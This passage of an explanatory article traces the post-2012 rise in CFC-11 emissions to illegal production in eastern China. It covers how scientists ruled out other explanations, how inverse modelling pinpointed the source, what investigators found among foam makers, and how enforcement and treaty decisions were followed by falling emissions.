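To test this properly they used two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and three reconstructions of the actual winds since 2000. They ran the models with emissions held at the 2012 level and again with the increase that they had derived from the box model:

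| Emissions in the model after 2012 | Simulated fall in CFC-11 | Simulated gap between hemispheres |
|---|---|---|
| Held constant | Faster than observed | Did not grow |
| Full increase | Slower than observed | Grew |

Neither run matched the observed fall, so the truth probably lay between them. When the group ran the model with the 2012 winds repeated, most of the mismatch in the second run disappeared. Winds had evidently contributed to the slowdown, and the box model had counted their effect as emissions. The group concluded that it might have overestimated the rise by up to 50%, which would reduce 13 Gg to about 6.5 Gg.

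Circulation could not explain everything, though, because the gap between the hemispheres did not grow in any simulation with constant emissions. The models disagreed about how much of the slowdown the winds caused, so the 50% was a cautious upper limit. Later work largely removed this doubt. In a Toronto talk, *The surprising case of CFC-11*, Montzka (2020) said that the original simulations had exaggerated the effect of the winds, which actually accounted for less than 10% of the slowdown.

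An instrument fault was the easiest explanation to rule out, because the slowdown appeared at every site. It appeared first in the north and later in the south, as expected if the gas were spreading from a northern source. A World Meteorological Organization assessment later in 2018 added AGAGE's measurements, which confirmed the rise in emissions but put it slightly lower, at about 10 Gg.

### A leaking bank or an accidental by-product?

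The bank was another possible source, since it held many years' worth of emissions. In 2009, the Protocol's technical advisers estimated that it had held 1,420 Gg in 2008. That year's emissions of 55 Gg were 3.9% of that amount. Without new production, subtracting each year's emissions leaves about 1,200 Gg at the start of 2012 and 960 Gg at the start of 2016. For the bank to account for all emissions, its leak rate would have had to be 4.2% in 2012 and 7.1% in 2016. NOAA similarly states in its fact sheet that the rate would have had to double over ten years, from 3.5% to 7%.

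Old foam is unlikely to have caused the rise in emissions. Demolishing buildings releases some CFC-11, but buildings are demolished gradually. A rise from demolition should also have appeared first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. According to NOAA, stocks outside foam were too small to support a substantial new use.

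Nobody knew the size of the bank precisely, but even if it had held twice as much CFC-11 in 2008, the leak rate would still have had to rise by nearly half between 2012 and 2016. Allowing for the winds reduces the required rise more. If they accounted for half the increase in emissions after 2012, the 2016 leak rate in the original example would be a little over 6%, which is still a steep rise in four years. Montzka and colleagues called such an increase improbable, which seems fair, but they could not rule it out from concentrations alone.

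Factories can also produce some CFC-11 by accident when they react chlorinated methanes with fluorine compounds to make HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues expected the amount to be fairly small and thought that factories would capture most of it and recycle or destroy it. They did not measure it, so this was the least tested of the alternatives. Eastern Asia was already emitting plenty of HCFC-22 before 2012, but the polluted air reaching Mauna Loa then contained no extra CFC-11. If the CFC-11 that later arrived with HCFC-22 was a by-product, some change in how factories operated must have started the leak.

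Even if factories had made the CFC-11 by accident, the official figures would still have been wrong. The Protocol requires governments to report all CFC production, including by-products and feedstock. For CFC-11, they reported a total of less than 0.5 Gg a year after 2010, which left out several gigagrams a year.

New production was therefore the best remaining explanation, although the group had not seen a factory, a shipment or a sale. The evidence was strong that emissions had risen and reasonably strong that the gas was newly produced. It was weak on the amounts involved, because emissions could have risen by anywhere from about 6 Gg to 18 Gg and some of the new CFC-11 might still have been in foam.

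### Why did detection take five years?

An extra 13 Gg of CFC-11 emissions a year adds only 0.57 ppt, or about 0.25%, to the global average in the first year. Monthly averages at a single NOAA site typically varied by 0.08% to 0.14%, or 0.2 to 0.3 ppt. The extra emissions would take four to six months to add that much, and the global average was falling at the same time.

Combining twelve sites reduces this noise. The uncertainty in the global yearly average was 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, equivalent to 1.5 to 3 Gg of emissions. On instrument precision alone, NOAA could have noticed a full 13 Gg increase within about a year. But emissions rose gradually, and the 2013 estimate of 58.7 ± 5.3 Gg is hard to distinguish from the earlier average of 54 Gg. The calculation also requires about six months of measurements after the year it covers, so the much clearer figure for 2014 could not have been ready before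 mid-2015.

By then the main obstacle was the weather. Winds high above the tropics switch direction and back again over roughly 28 months, and this cycle changes how much air sinks from the stratosphere. Later research, which Chipperfield and colleagues summarise, found that the cycle typically shifts the estimate of a single year's emissions by about 6 Gg, and sometimes by 10 Gg. One or even two high years could therefore be a false alarm. These errors largely cancel out over three to five years, but waiting that long meant letting the emissions continue.

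The scientists' expectations probably also slowed them down. The treaty had worked for decades, and no major CFC had shown a sustained rise in emissions since controls began. Forecasts of CFC-11 had been wrong since 2002 without anyone proving a violation, so another mismatch could easily look like one more fault in the models. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues wrote in the abstract for a 2016 conference talk, *On the Uneven Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11*, that "it seems improbable that this anomaly is due to increased emissions". Their slides show why they hesitated. The team put the apparent rise at 18 Gg, but also estimated that the flow of CFC-11 down from the stratosphere had at times been 16 Gg above normal.

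The group's view changed over the next two years:

| | Slowdown in the fall of CFC-11 | Estimated rise in emissions | Explanation the group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 talk | 40% | about 18 Gg a year | Undecided, with circulation a leading suspect |
| 2017 talk | 50% | about 15 Gg a year | Both circulation and higher emissions |
| 2018 paper | about 50% | 13 ± 5 Gg a year | New production, with some help from circulation |

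The estimated rise became smaller as the group became more confident that it was real. Another year of data showed that the slowdown was lasting, and the three-dimensional models showed that winds could not have caused all of it. The abstract for the 2017 talk still described the underlying cause as "unclear".

*Nature* received the paper on 7 November 2017, accepted it on 19 March 2018 and published it online on 16 May. Emissions had begun to rise about five years earlier. The scientists presented the anomaly in public roughly three years after the rise began, then spent most of the next two years ruling out innocent explanations and getting the paper through review.

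## How were the emissions traced to eastern China and to foam factories?

Polluted air reaching Mauna Loa pointed to eastern Asia, but not to any one country. In the summer of 2018 campaigners and journalists asked Chinese foam makers what they were using, and many said CFC-11. In May 2019 a separate team of atmospheric scientists showed that about half of the global rise, and perhaps more, came from eastern China.

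### Two stations downwind

The scientists relied on monitoring stations at Gosan, on the island of Jeju off the south coast of South Korea, and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. These stations are useful because polluted air reaches them, whereas NOAA's staff avoid polluted air when they fill their flasks. The stations' automatic instruments record the clean background concentration of CFC-11 when the wind comes off the open ocean, and a jump lasting hours or days when it comes from an industrial region.

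These spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, who led the study, said signals at stations outside Asia were consistent with declining emissions.

Spikes can get bigger without a rise in emissions, because the wind may have blown from China more often, or the air may have been stiller, so that pollution built up before it moved on. To separate the effects of weather and emissions, scientists use inverse modelling, which uses measured concentrations and weather records to work out where a gas was released and how much.

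### How inverse modelling works

Suppose that clean air contains 230 ppt of CFC-11 and a station records 235.4 ppt on Monday, an excess of 5.4 ppt. Researchers use a computer model of the winds to trace thousands of imaginary particles backwards from the station over the days or weeks before the reading. Only particles that passed close to the ground could have picked up gas there. Researchers count the low-level particles in each square of a map to work out how much a steady source in that square would have raised Monday's reading.

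If there were only two possible source regions, A and B, two days with different winds would be enough:

| | Added by each Gg a year from A | Added by each Gg a year from B | Measured excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 ppt | 0.1 ppt | 5.4 ppt |
| Thursday | 0.1 ppt | 0.5 ppt | 3.0 ppt |

The only emissions that fit both days are 10 Gg a year from A and 4 Gg a year from B. On Monday, for example, 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4.

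Real cases are messier, because there are many squares and both the readings and the modelled winds contain errors. If the wind from A always crosses B on its way to the station, even thousands of readings may not separate the two. Many different maps of emissions then fit about equally well. Researchers therefore start with a first guess for each square and state how uncertain it is. A statistical fit then looks for the emissions that make this total as small as possible:

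sum over all readings of (measured − predicted)² ÷ (error in reading and model)²
\+ sum over all squares of (emissions − first guess)² ÷ (uncertainty of first guess)²

The first line penalises emissions that don't match the readings, and the second penalises emissions far from the first guess. The result is a compromise, and how much the first guess matters depends on how often air from the region reaches a station. Take a first guess of 6 ± 3 Gg a year for a single region:

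| What the readings alone imply | Result of the fit |
|---|---|
| 14 ± 1.5 (the station often receives air from the region) | 12.4 ± 1.3 |
| 14 ± 12 (it hardly ever does) | 6.5 ± 2.9 |

In the second case, the fit has mostly returned the first guess. An inverse model therefore produces an estimate even for a region the stations barely sample, and readers have to check the uncertainty to see how much the measurements contributed.

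### A doubling centred on Shandong and Hebei

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, applied this approach to the readings from Gosan and Hateruma. They used two wind models, NAME and FLEXPART, and four statistical methods, which protects against a mistake in any one model or method. But all four methods used the same readings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

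Emissions from eastern mainland China averaged 6.4 ± 1.2 Gg a year in 2008–2012 and 13.4 ± 1.7 Gg a year in 2014–2017. The increase came mainly from around the northeastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* compares the climate effect of the extra gas to that of London's yearly carbon dioxide emissions.

The paper gives the rise as 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year, a cautious range. If the errors in the two periods' estimates, 1.2 and 1.7, were independent, they would combine to about 2.1. The published 3.0 is close to their sum, which would be the error if one estimate were too low and the other too high. Still, the rise is more than twice its uncertainty. A later study of the same two stations, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), put the 2008–2012 level slightly higher, at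 7.2 ± 1.5 Gg, which would make the increase a little smaller.

Rigby's team concluded that eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the size of the global rise, because a 7 Gg increase is 40% of 17.5 Gg but 60% of just under 12 Gg. They wrote "at least" because the two stations cover only the eastern part of China well. They found no significant increase in any other eastern Asian country, or in other regions with enough measurements to detect one.

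### Old foam or new gas?

Rigby and colleagues thought new production and use more likely than the obvious innocent explanation, old foam, partly because of the quantities. Eastern mainland China emitted about 56 Gg in four years (four times the annual average of 13.4 Gg is nearer 54), while the estimated bank for the whole of China was only 54 Gg. On either figure, old products would have had to release practically all their gas.

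The estimate of China's bank may be too low, though. Emissions of 6.4 Gg a year are already 12% of the estimated 54 Gg, about three times the share of the world's bank that was emitted in 2008. Either China's bank was larger than estimated, or some of the gas was newly made even before 2012. But a larger bank doesn't explain the increase, because the leak rate would still have had to double within a few years.

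That would have required someone to start breaking up old foam on a huge scale. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel looked for signs of this. Its final report on the unexpected emissions, TEAP (2019), calculated that releasing 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in a year would require breaking up 35 to 50 million European or Asian refrigerators. By the same ratio, the 7,000-tonne rise in eastern China would require 19 to 27 million. China was scrapping about 15 million a year, and many of those would have contained newer gases.

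One promising candidate was a company in Hebei that had been shredding old foam to make lightweight bricks. It reported using 2.86 million cubic metres of foam between 2011 and 2018. Even assuming that all of this foam contained CFC-11 and that half the gas escaped, the panel estimated emissions of no more than 850 tonnes a year.

The location of the emissions also did not fit old foam as the source. According to UNEP's *Summaries of presentations by members of the assessment panels*, manufacturers in Europe and North America produced about 70% of this kind of foam made before 2006, and most of it stayed there.

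### What the map left out

The fit could trace emissions to one or two provinces but not to a specific site, because air from Shandong travels hundreds of kilometres and mixes with gas from many places before it reaches Gosan.

It also couldn't distinguish factories that made CFC-11 from factories that used it, and the two may be far apart. TEAP estimated that a crude, unregulated chemical plant might leak up to 10% of the CFC-11 it made. Spraying insulating foam releases around 25% of the CFC-11 in it, and making foam for appliances releases about 4%. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* mentions hidden chemical plants in Inner Mongolia. If those plants sold CFC-11 to a firm spraying foam in Shandong, an accurate map could show most of the emissions in Shandong.

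The remaining 40% to 60% of the global rise might have come from western China or from other countries without a nearby station. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* states that the study could not determine which industry was responsible, so someone had to find that out by asking.

### What foam makers told EIA

EIA began investigating right after the first scientific paper appeared in May 2018. UPI (2018) reports that EIA's researchers searched online and found 25 Chinese factories that made foam or sold its main ingredients. They reached 21, and 18 admitted using CFC-11. "They were quite blasé," EIA's Avipsa Mahapatra said. The 18 firms were in ten provinces.

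EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presents this as conclusive proof that use of CFC-11 was "widespread and pervasive" in the industry. Eighteen out of 21 is a striking result, but the firms were not a random sample, because EIA had picked companies it could find online. According to Global Insulation, EIA also thought that as many as 3,500 small and medium-sized companies might have switched to CFC-11. Eighteen firms are about 0.5% of that number.

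The researchers had posed as buyers, according to Firstpost's *Factories in China still using illegal ozone-depleting CFCs*. Sellers were probably more candid with them than they would have been with an inspector, but they also had a reason to recommend their product. Several told the researchers that CFC-11 was both better and cheaper. A seller might also have exaggerated how common its use was to reassure a nervous customer.

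Some of the market estimates look exaggerated. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) cites a seller who put CFC-11's share at 70%, and describes legal stock that was kept "just for show". Cooling Post reports another estimate, that CFC-11's market share was ten times that of HCFC-141b, the main legal substitute. That can't have been true of China as a whole. Governments in Asia and the Pacific reported using about 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b a year at the time. Even if China accounted for only half of this, ten times as much CFC-11 would be 250,000 tonnes a year, while the whole world made 350,000 to 400,000 tonnes a year at the peak in the 1980s. The estimate may have described only one part of the trade.

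The admissions themselves are more believable, because EIA later obtained foam samples from some of the firms and independent laboratories found CFC-11 in them, according to *Tip of the Iceberg*, which EIA published for the November 2018 treaty meeting. The tests don't measure how much CFC-11 the industry used, but they show that these sellers weren't just boasting.

### Xingfu

New York Times reporters Chris Buckley and Henry Fountain visited Xingfu, a town in Shandong with around 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. Their June 2018 article, *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*, quotes factory owners by name. Zhang Wenbo, who made refrigerators, said that he and many other small manufacturers had used CFC-11 until recently. "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent," he said. "That's how we survived."

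Zhang added that until the previous year nobody had told him it damaged the atmosphere, and that nobody had come to check. Moments later four officials walked into his factory, gave him a leaflet listing environmental violations and ordered him to close.

The reporters also found official documents. These are better evidence than the interviews because local officials had little reason to exaggerate a failure of their own enforcement. A Shandong environment office wrote in 2016 of "quite vigorous illegal production of outmoded CFC-11". In 2017 Shao Changying, an environment official in the province, reported that foam makers were still using a large volume of it. In 2016, when the American scientists were still wondering whether the weather explained their measurements, officials in Shandong knew that people were making CFC-11. They may not have known that production was large enough to affect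 the whole atmosphere.

Shandong officials had closed some of the plants. One they shut in 2012 had made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in 11 months and dumped waste that killed fish at nearby farms, according to a court verdict. Liu Le, a refrigeration expert in the province, told officials that such businesses often had no registration or even a name, and that some moved regularly. "They produce for a while until they're discovered, and then move on," he told the reporters.

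### Why return to CFC-11?

HCFC-141b was a convenient replacement for CFC-11 because the two chemicals are similar, which also made it easy to switch back. TEAP found that a manufacturer could use CFC-11 in an HCFC-141b recipe with minimal adjustment.

By 2013 firms had a reason to do so, because the Protocol had begun to limit HCFC-141b in developing countries. Reported consumption in Asia and the Pacific fell by 22%, from 86,103 tonnes in 2012 to 67,303 in 2013, and then to 49,390 by 2017. Part of the drop came from factories switching to other gases as planned, but firms that had not switched faced a shrinking supply. Fan Jingang, a chemical factory owner in Shandong, told The New York Times that the cuts had made HCFC-141b unaffordable. He said he had stopped making foam and did not use illegal chemicals.

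The evidence on prices is thinner. One company representative told EIA that HCFC-141b cost $150 a tonne more than CFC-11, or 15 cents a kilogram. TEAP collected these prices:

| Gas for making foam | Price per kilogram | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | $2.20 | One offer for sale |
| HCFC-141b | $1.50–3.00 | Usual past range, before duties |
| HCFC-141b | $3.50–3.70 | Online advertisement, confirmed with industry |
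| HFCs | $8–11 | Earlier panel reports |
| HFOs, a newer type with little effect on the climate | $11–17 | Earlier panel reports |

At the advertised price the panel cited, CFC-11 was $1.30 to $1.50 a kilogram cheaper than HCFC-141b. That is nine or ten times the gap EIA heard about, which was $150 a tonne, or 15 cents a kilogram. The size of the gap matters because CFC-11's molecules are about 17% heavier, so a kilogram of it produces less gas. Replacing a kilogram of HCFC-141b would take roughly 1.17 kilograms of CFC-11. At $2.20 a kilogram, the extra would cost about 38 cents, which is more than the whole saving on EIA's figure but well under half the saving on the panel's. If EIA's figure was right, firms probably went back to CFC-11 more because it was available and they liked the foam it made than because of its price. Ge Changqing, a manager at a legal chemical company, told the reporters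 that CFC-11 had a better "foaming effect" as well as being cheaper.

Safer substitutes did not suit small workshops. HFCs and HFOs cost several times as much, and flammable hydrocarbons required new equipment that only larger factories could easily pay for. Firms founded after September 2007 could not get money from the Multilateral Fund to convert. Some manufacturers may also have believed, wrongly, that CFC-11 made foam less likely to burn. Several Chinese patent applications from 2017 and 2018 included CFC-11 in recipes for fireproof building materials, although the panel knew of no such product on sale.

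Demand for insulation was also growing as China tightened its energy standards for buildings. In December 2012, just before emissions rose, the government lifted a suspension on the use of plastic foam insulation that it had imposed after a series of fires. But construction can't fully explain the emissions, because they stayed high until at least 2017, even though new fire rules in 2015 had again greatly reduced the use of polyurethane foam in buildings.

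### Did the foam makers know?

Large manufacturers buy their ingredients separately and would almost certainly know which gas they were using. Small ones usually buy drums of polyol, one of the two liquids that react to form the foam, which a supplier has already mixed with the gas. This mixture is the "white agent" that EIA's contacts were selling. TEAP points out that a workshop could use one of these drums without knowing what was in it, and that a supplier could export it under a false label. Zhang clearly knew he had a choice of gases, even if he didn't know one of them was illegal.

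The panel first said that multinational suppliers were unlikely to risk their reputations by knowingly using CFC-11. It deleted that remark from its final report, citing Volkswagen and Enron as large companies that had taken such risks.

The panel reached its own conclusion about foam largely by elimination. Spray-can makers already had cheap hydrocarbons, and makers of soft furniture foam had dichloromethane, which was also very cheap. Only a few large cooling machines still ran on CFC-11. That left rigid insulating foam, where firms had a motive and an easy way to switch to CFC-11. The panel called new use there "likely" and noted that CFC-11 was on the market. One online advertisement in May 2018 set a minimum order of 15.5 tonnes, and by July the link no longer worked.

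### Measurements and confessions

In June 2018, it was still possible that the foam makers were all telling the truth but did not explain the global rise. David Sherry, a British expert on ozone-depleting chemicals who had worked in China, told The New York Times that it was "a very large amount to appear so suddenly". EIA responded to such doubts in its July report, calculating that the use its contacts described could account for most of the emissions. But the calculation extrapolated from 18 firms to a whole industry, and it relied on what sellers had told people they thought were customers.

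The measurements at Gosan and Hateruma answered much of Sherry's doubt. They showed, without relying on anyone's honesty, that several thousand extra tonnes a year were coming from eastern China. They also showed that emissions had doubled since 2012, whereas interviews in 2018 could show only that firms were using CFC-11 at the time.

The air data couldn't show why the emissions occurred or who was responsible. The foam samples and the court verdict connected the gas to particular businesses, and Shandong's own reports said the production there was illegal. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* adds that most of the foam industry was in the area the scientists had identified. This supports the foam explanation only modestly, since eastern China also has many other kinds of factory.

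Neither enquiry found the main producers. The plant in the court case made about 1.2 Gg a year, and TEAP doubted that small plants alone could have supplied enough CFC-11 to explain the emissions.

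## Did exposure end the emissions, and how much illegal production had there been?

World emissions of CFC-11 fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, soon after scientists and campaigners made the illegal production public. More than half of the fall seems to have come from eastern China. But measurements of related gases suggest that production there began to drop before the first paper came out. Estimates of how much CFC-11 the illegal plants made still differ by a factor of four.

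### Raids and inspections

In July 2018, the month EIA published its survey of foam makers, China's environment ministry demolished two hidden CFC-11 plants, and it destroyed a third in May 2019. The government described all three in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019).

| Plant | Hiding place | Carbon tetrachloride on site | CFC-11 on site |
|---|---|---|---|
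| Dandong, Liaoning province | Behind a seafood-processing workshop | 145 tonnes | none listed |
| Mengzhou, Henan province | Idle plant of a machinery firm | 32.6 tonnes | 29.9 tonnes |
| Bo'ai, Henan province | Idle workshop of a resin manufacturer | about 70 tonnes | 13 tonnes |

By October 2019 police had arrested two suspects, a third had surrendered, five were out on bail and three were still at large. None of the cases had reached a verdict.

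Between August and October 2018, inspectors also visited 1,172 companies that made foam or mixed the ingredients for it. They tested products from 394 of them and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $34,000 each. At the prices TEAP had collected, a firm saved roughly $1,000 for every tonne of HCFC-141b it replaced with CFC-11. The average fine therefore equalled the saving on about 34 tonnes, which would hurt a small workshop much more than a large supplier.

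A second campaign in the summer of 2019 covered 656 companies in 11 provinces. Inspectors tested products from 322 of them and sent samples from 37 to laboratories for retesting, but the results were still pending when the government reported. If most of those samples contained banned gas, inspectors were finding it far more often than in 2018, when they fined 1.5% of the companies they tested. That could mean they had become better at choosing which companies to inspect.

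The government also began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, which sixteen Chinese companies produced as a by-product of making other chemicals. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors at all sixteen every day, in two-week shifts. It also ordered the companies to install meters that report their output online. Seven had done so by September 2019, and the meters became compulsory in 2020. Monitoring these companies was probably the most useful of the new controls, because sixteen large plants are much easier to supervise than thousands of foam workshops.

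Other measures included six regional testing laboratories and portable gas detectors for the provinces. Ten makers of HCFC-22 offered informants between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000). The government planned to start monitoring the air for ozone-depleting gases in 2022. According to UNEP (2019), Chinese authorities accepted that their local environment offices and testing facilities needed strengthening.

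Tougher legislation took longer. The Chinese government had promised to revise its ozone rules in 2020, but the State Council's *Regulations on Administration of Ozone-Depleting Substances (Revised in 2023)* (2023) came three years late.

### The treaty's response

In November 2018, six months after the first paper, nearly 150 of the Protocol's members met in Quito and unanimously adopted the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, which expressed "serious concern" and asked the treaty's scientific and technical panels to investigate. It also asked every member to enforce the CFC-11 phase-out and to tell the Secretariat about any possible breach that might have contributed to the emissions.

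The Environmental Investigation Agency (2019) reported that at the meeting in Rome a year later, some governments wanted to review the treaty's institutions, while others wanted to focus on accountability and the unanswered questions about illegal production. By then the scientific panel had preliminary data showing that emissions were falling.

The result was the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, which asks countries to explain the circumstances "without undue delay" if they learn from information on CFC-11 emissions that they have exceeded their limits. It encourages governments to keep feedstock out of illegal production and to report how they dealt with significant cases. It also asks scientists to identify gaps in air monitoring and suggest ways of warning governments earlier.

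Neither decision names China or finds any country in breach. The Rome decision refers to China's report only by its document number, in a paragraph thanking members for information. North Korea later lost trading rights over excess production and consumption that it had reported itself, whereas China faced no penalty for thousands of tonnes of unreported CFC-11. This is partly because the Protocol's procedure favours governments that cooperate, and China was closing plants. But a government deciding whether to report honestly might wrongly conclude from the two cases that hiding excess production is safer than reporting it.

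### How far did emissions fall?

Two papers in *Nature* reported the results in February 2021: a global study led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA and a study of eastern China led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea. The main figures below are in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) and in the 2021 report by Chipperfield and colleagues for the treaty's scientific panel.

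| Period | World emissions (Gg a year) | Eastern China (Gg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 69 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2018 | 70 ± 10 | between the 2014–2017 and 2019 levels |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

World emissions of CFC-11 fell by 18 ± 6 Gg in one year. As with the earlier rise, uncertainty about the gas's lifetime affects the estimated totals much more than the estimated change from year to year.

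Both monitoring networks recorded the change. By late 2019 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 2.3 ppt a year, faster than at any time since measurements began in the 1970s. The gap between the hemispheres narrowed from 2.9 ppt to 2.1 ppt. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, other polluting gases from Asia still rose together in autumn 2019, but CFC-11 no longer rose with them. Montzka's team corrected for changes in the winds, which had complicated the 2018 paper. The pandemic can't have caused the change, since it disrupted the economy only from 2020.

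Annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell by 10 ± 3 Gg from their 2014–2017 level, mainly in Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where emissions had risen. This accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global decline.

World emissions were therefore back to about where they had been before 2013, but they should have been lower still, because the bank was emptying. NOAA puts the remaining excess in 2019 at 2 to 24 Gg. Leaks from foam already made with illegal CFC-11 could explain this excess without any new production. The global study estimated that the illegal trade had left 90 to 725 Gg in new foam. If that foam leaked at the bank's average rate of about 3% a year, it would release 3 to 22 Gg a year, which is almost the same range. Some of the excess could also have come from secret production, which measurements of CFC-11 alone couldn't distinguish from leaking foam.

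### Did production stop before the exposure?

Other gases better indicate when production fell. To make CFC-11, a plant replaces one of the four chlorine atoms in carbon tetrachloride with fluorine. Replacing two makes CFC-12, and most plants produce some of each. A working plant can therefore leak carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, while a workshop that only blows foam with CFC-11 would not be expected to leak carbon tetrachloride.

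Park's team estimated eastern China's emissions of both gases from the measurements at Gosan:

| Gas | Before the rise in CFC-11 | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride (Gg a year) | 6.0 ± 1.4 in 2011–2012 | 10.9 ± 2.0 in 2014–2017 | 6.2 ± 1.4 in 2018–2019 |
| CFC-12 (Gg a year) | 3.0 ± 1.2 in 2011–2012 | about the same until 2016 | 0.8 ± 0.9 in 2017–2019 |

Carbon tetrachloride emissions rose and fell much as expected if the chemical had been used to make CFC-11. An earlier study, *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*, had found signs of one or more new sources in Shandong after 2012. CFC-12 emissions are harder to interpret because they never rose. Park's team suggested that leaks from new production had offset the decline expected as old refrigerators disappeared.

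Emissions of CFC-12 fell after 2016 and those of carbon tetrachloride in about 2017, one to two years before the decline in CFC-11. Taken at face value, this means that production in eastern China was already shrinking when Montzka and colleagues published in May 2018. Foam makers could have kept emitting CFC-11 while they used up their stocks.

The dates are less certain than they look, though. Carbon tetrachloride emissions fell by 4.7 ± 2.4 Gg and CFC-12 emissions by 2.2 ± 1.5 Gg, assuming the errors are independent, so both falls are less than twice their uncertainties. Carbon tetrachloride also has other sources. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022 and exploration of potential new sources* found that the region still emitted 7.6 ± 1.7 Gg a year after the CFC-11 episode, and identified machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible causes.

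Some production may also have moved inland instead of stopping. Park's "eastern China" covers nine provinces and cities, including Shandong, Hebei and Liaoning, but not Henan or Inner Mongolia. Two of the three plants the ministry destroyed were in Henan. A plant there could have supplied foam makers in Shandong without its own leaks showing up clearly at Gosan.

World emissions of CFC-12 fit that possibility. They fell by 38 ± 15% between 2018 and 2019, to 21 ± 7 Gg, a drop of about 13 Gg. Eastern China can't have contributed much to this, because its CFC-12 emissions were already close to zero in 2017. Some of the drop may be error, since the yearly estimates normally vary by 13% to 17%. But if the drop was mostly real, a lot of the production that ended in 2018 or 2019 was outside eastern China.

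Local enforcement may explain an early decline in Shandong, where officials had reported illegal CFC-11 in 2016 and 2017. Emissions of HCFC-141b, the legal substitute, also began to rise again in 2017, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Some foam makers may have been switching back to it, although old foam made with HCFC-141b also releases the gas when scrapped.

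Exposure probably mattered more for the later fall in world emissions. Emissions in 2018 were still as high as the average for the previous four years, then fell by a quarter within a year of the national inspections. The University of Bristol said only that the enforcement had "likely" contributed. The decline in Shandong might have continued without publicity, but it is hard to see why emissions across the world would have fallen so suddenly in 2019. Provincial officials had known about illegal plants for years without stopping the trade, and a national campaign began only after other governments could see the problem in the air data.

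### From emissions to production

The extra CFC-11 in the air was only part of what the plants had made, because most of the gas in insulating foam stays there for years. If 5 of every 100 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 leak from the plant and a company sprays the other 95 into buildings as foam, about a quarter of the sprayed gas, or 24 tonnes, escapes. In that case, 29 tonnes reach the air quickly and 71 remain in the foam, so each extra tonne that scientists detect implies about 3.4 tonnes of production.

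The multiplier depends heavily on how firms used the gas. If they lost 4% of it, as refrigerator makers do, the multiplier would be about 11. Careless spraying could release half the gas, which would lower the multiplier to less than 2. Chipperfield and colleagues expected between 25% and 45% of the CFC-11 to escape during production and installation, which gives a multiplier of between 2 and 4.

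Someone also has to decide what emissions would have been without illegal production. The answer changes the total excess for 2012–2019 several times over:

| Assumption about emissions from the old bank | Total excess, 2012–2019 |
|---|---|
| They would have stayed at the 2008–2012 average | 70 Gg |
| They would have kept declining as they had in 2002–2012 | 120 Gg |
| They would have dropped steeply after 2010, as in TEAP's inventory | 175–440 Gg |

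The first assumption probably understates illegal production, because a bank should leak less over time if nobody adds to it. The steep drop in the third depends on TEAP's assumptions about old products, such as a 25-year life for large cooling machines containing CFC-11. Montzka's team found that assuming a 35-year life and slightly higher past production brought the forecast close to the second assumption.

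Using several of these forecasts, the global study estimated excess emissions of 17 to 37 Gg a year in 2014–2018. After allowing for the gas that remained in foam, it estimated illegal production at 25 to 100 Gg a year between 2013 and 2018. TEAP's estimate was 40 to 70 Gg. Production of 100 Gg a year would be extraordinary, because all developing countries together reported making less than 50 Gg a year at their peak in the late 1990s, when they could still legally produce CFC-11.

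The estimate of 90 to 725 Gg left in foam also seems too high at its upper end. Seven years of production at 100 Gg a year would total 700 Gg, even before subtracting what escaped. Leaving 725 Gg in foam would have required more production than the study's estimate of likely production.

Park's team combined the emissions of all three gases and estimated that plants in eastern China made 118 Gg of CFC-11 in 2013–2018, with a range of 74 to 165 Gg. That averages about 20 Gg a year. Eastern China may have accounted for 60% of the rise in emissions. If it also accounted for 60% of world production, the world total would be about 33 Gg a year, or 200 Gg over the six years. This scaling is rough, but it makes the lower part of the global range more believable than the upper part.

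### Why did inspectors find so little?

The three plants in the government's report held 42.9 tonnes of CFC-11 and about 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material, which could have made at most about 220 tonnes more. If producers in eastern China were making 20,000 tonnes a year, they would have made the combined total of about 263 tonnes in five days.

However, a seizure shows only how much was in the building that day. The Shandong plant that officials shut in 2012 had made about 100 tonnes a month. A plant working at that rate could have sold a thousand tonnes over the previous year and still have held just 30 tonnes when police arrived. The Dandong plant kept no production records, so nobody can work out its output from paperwork.

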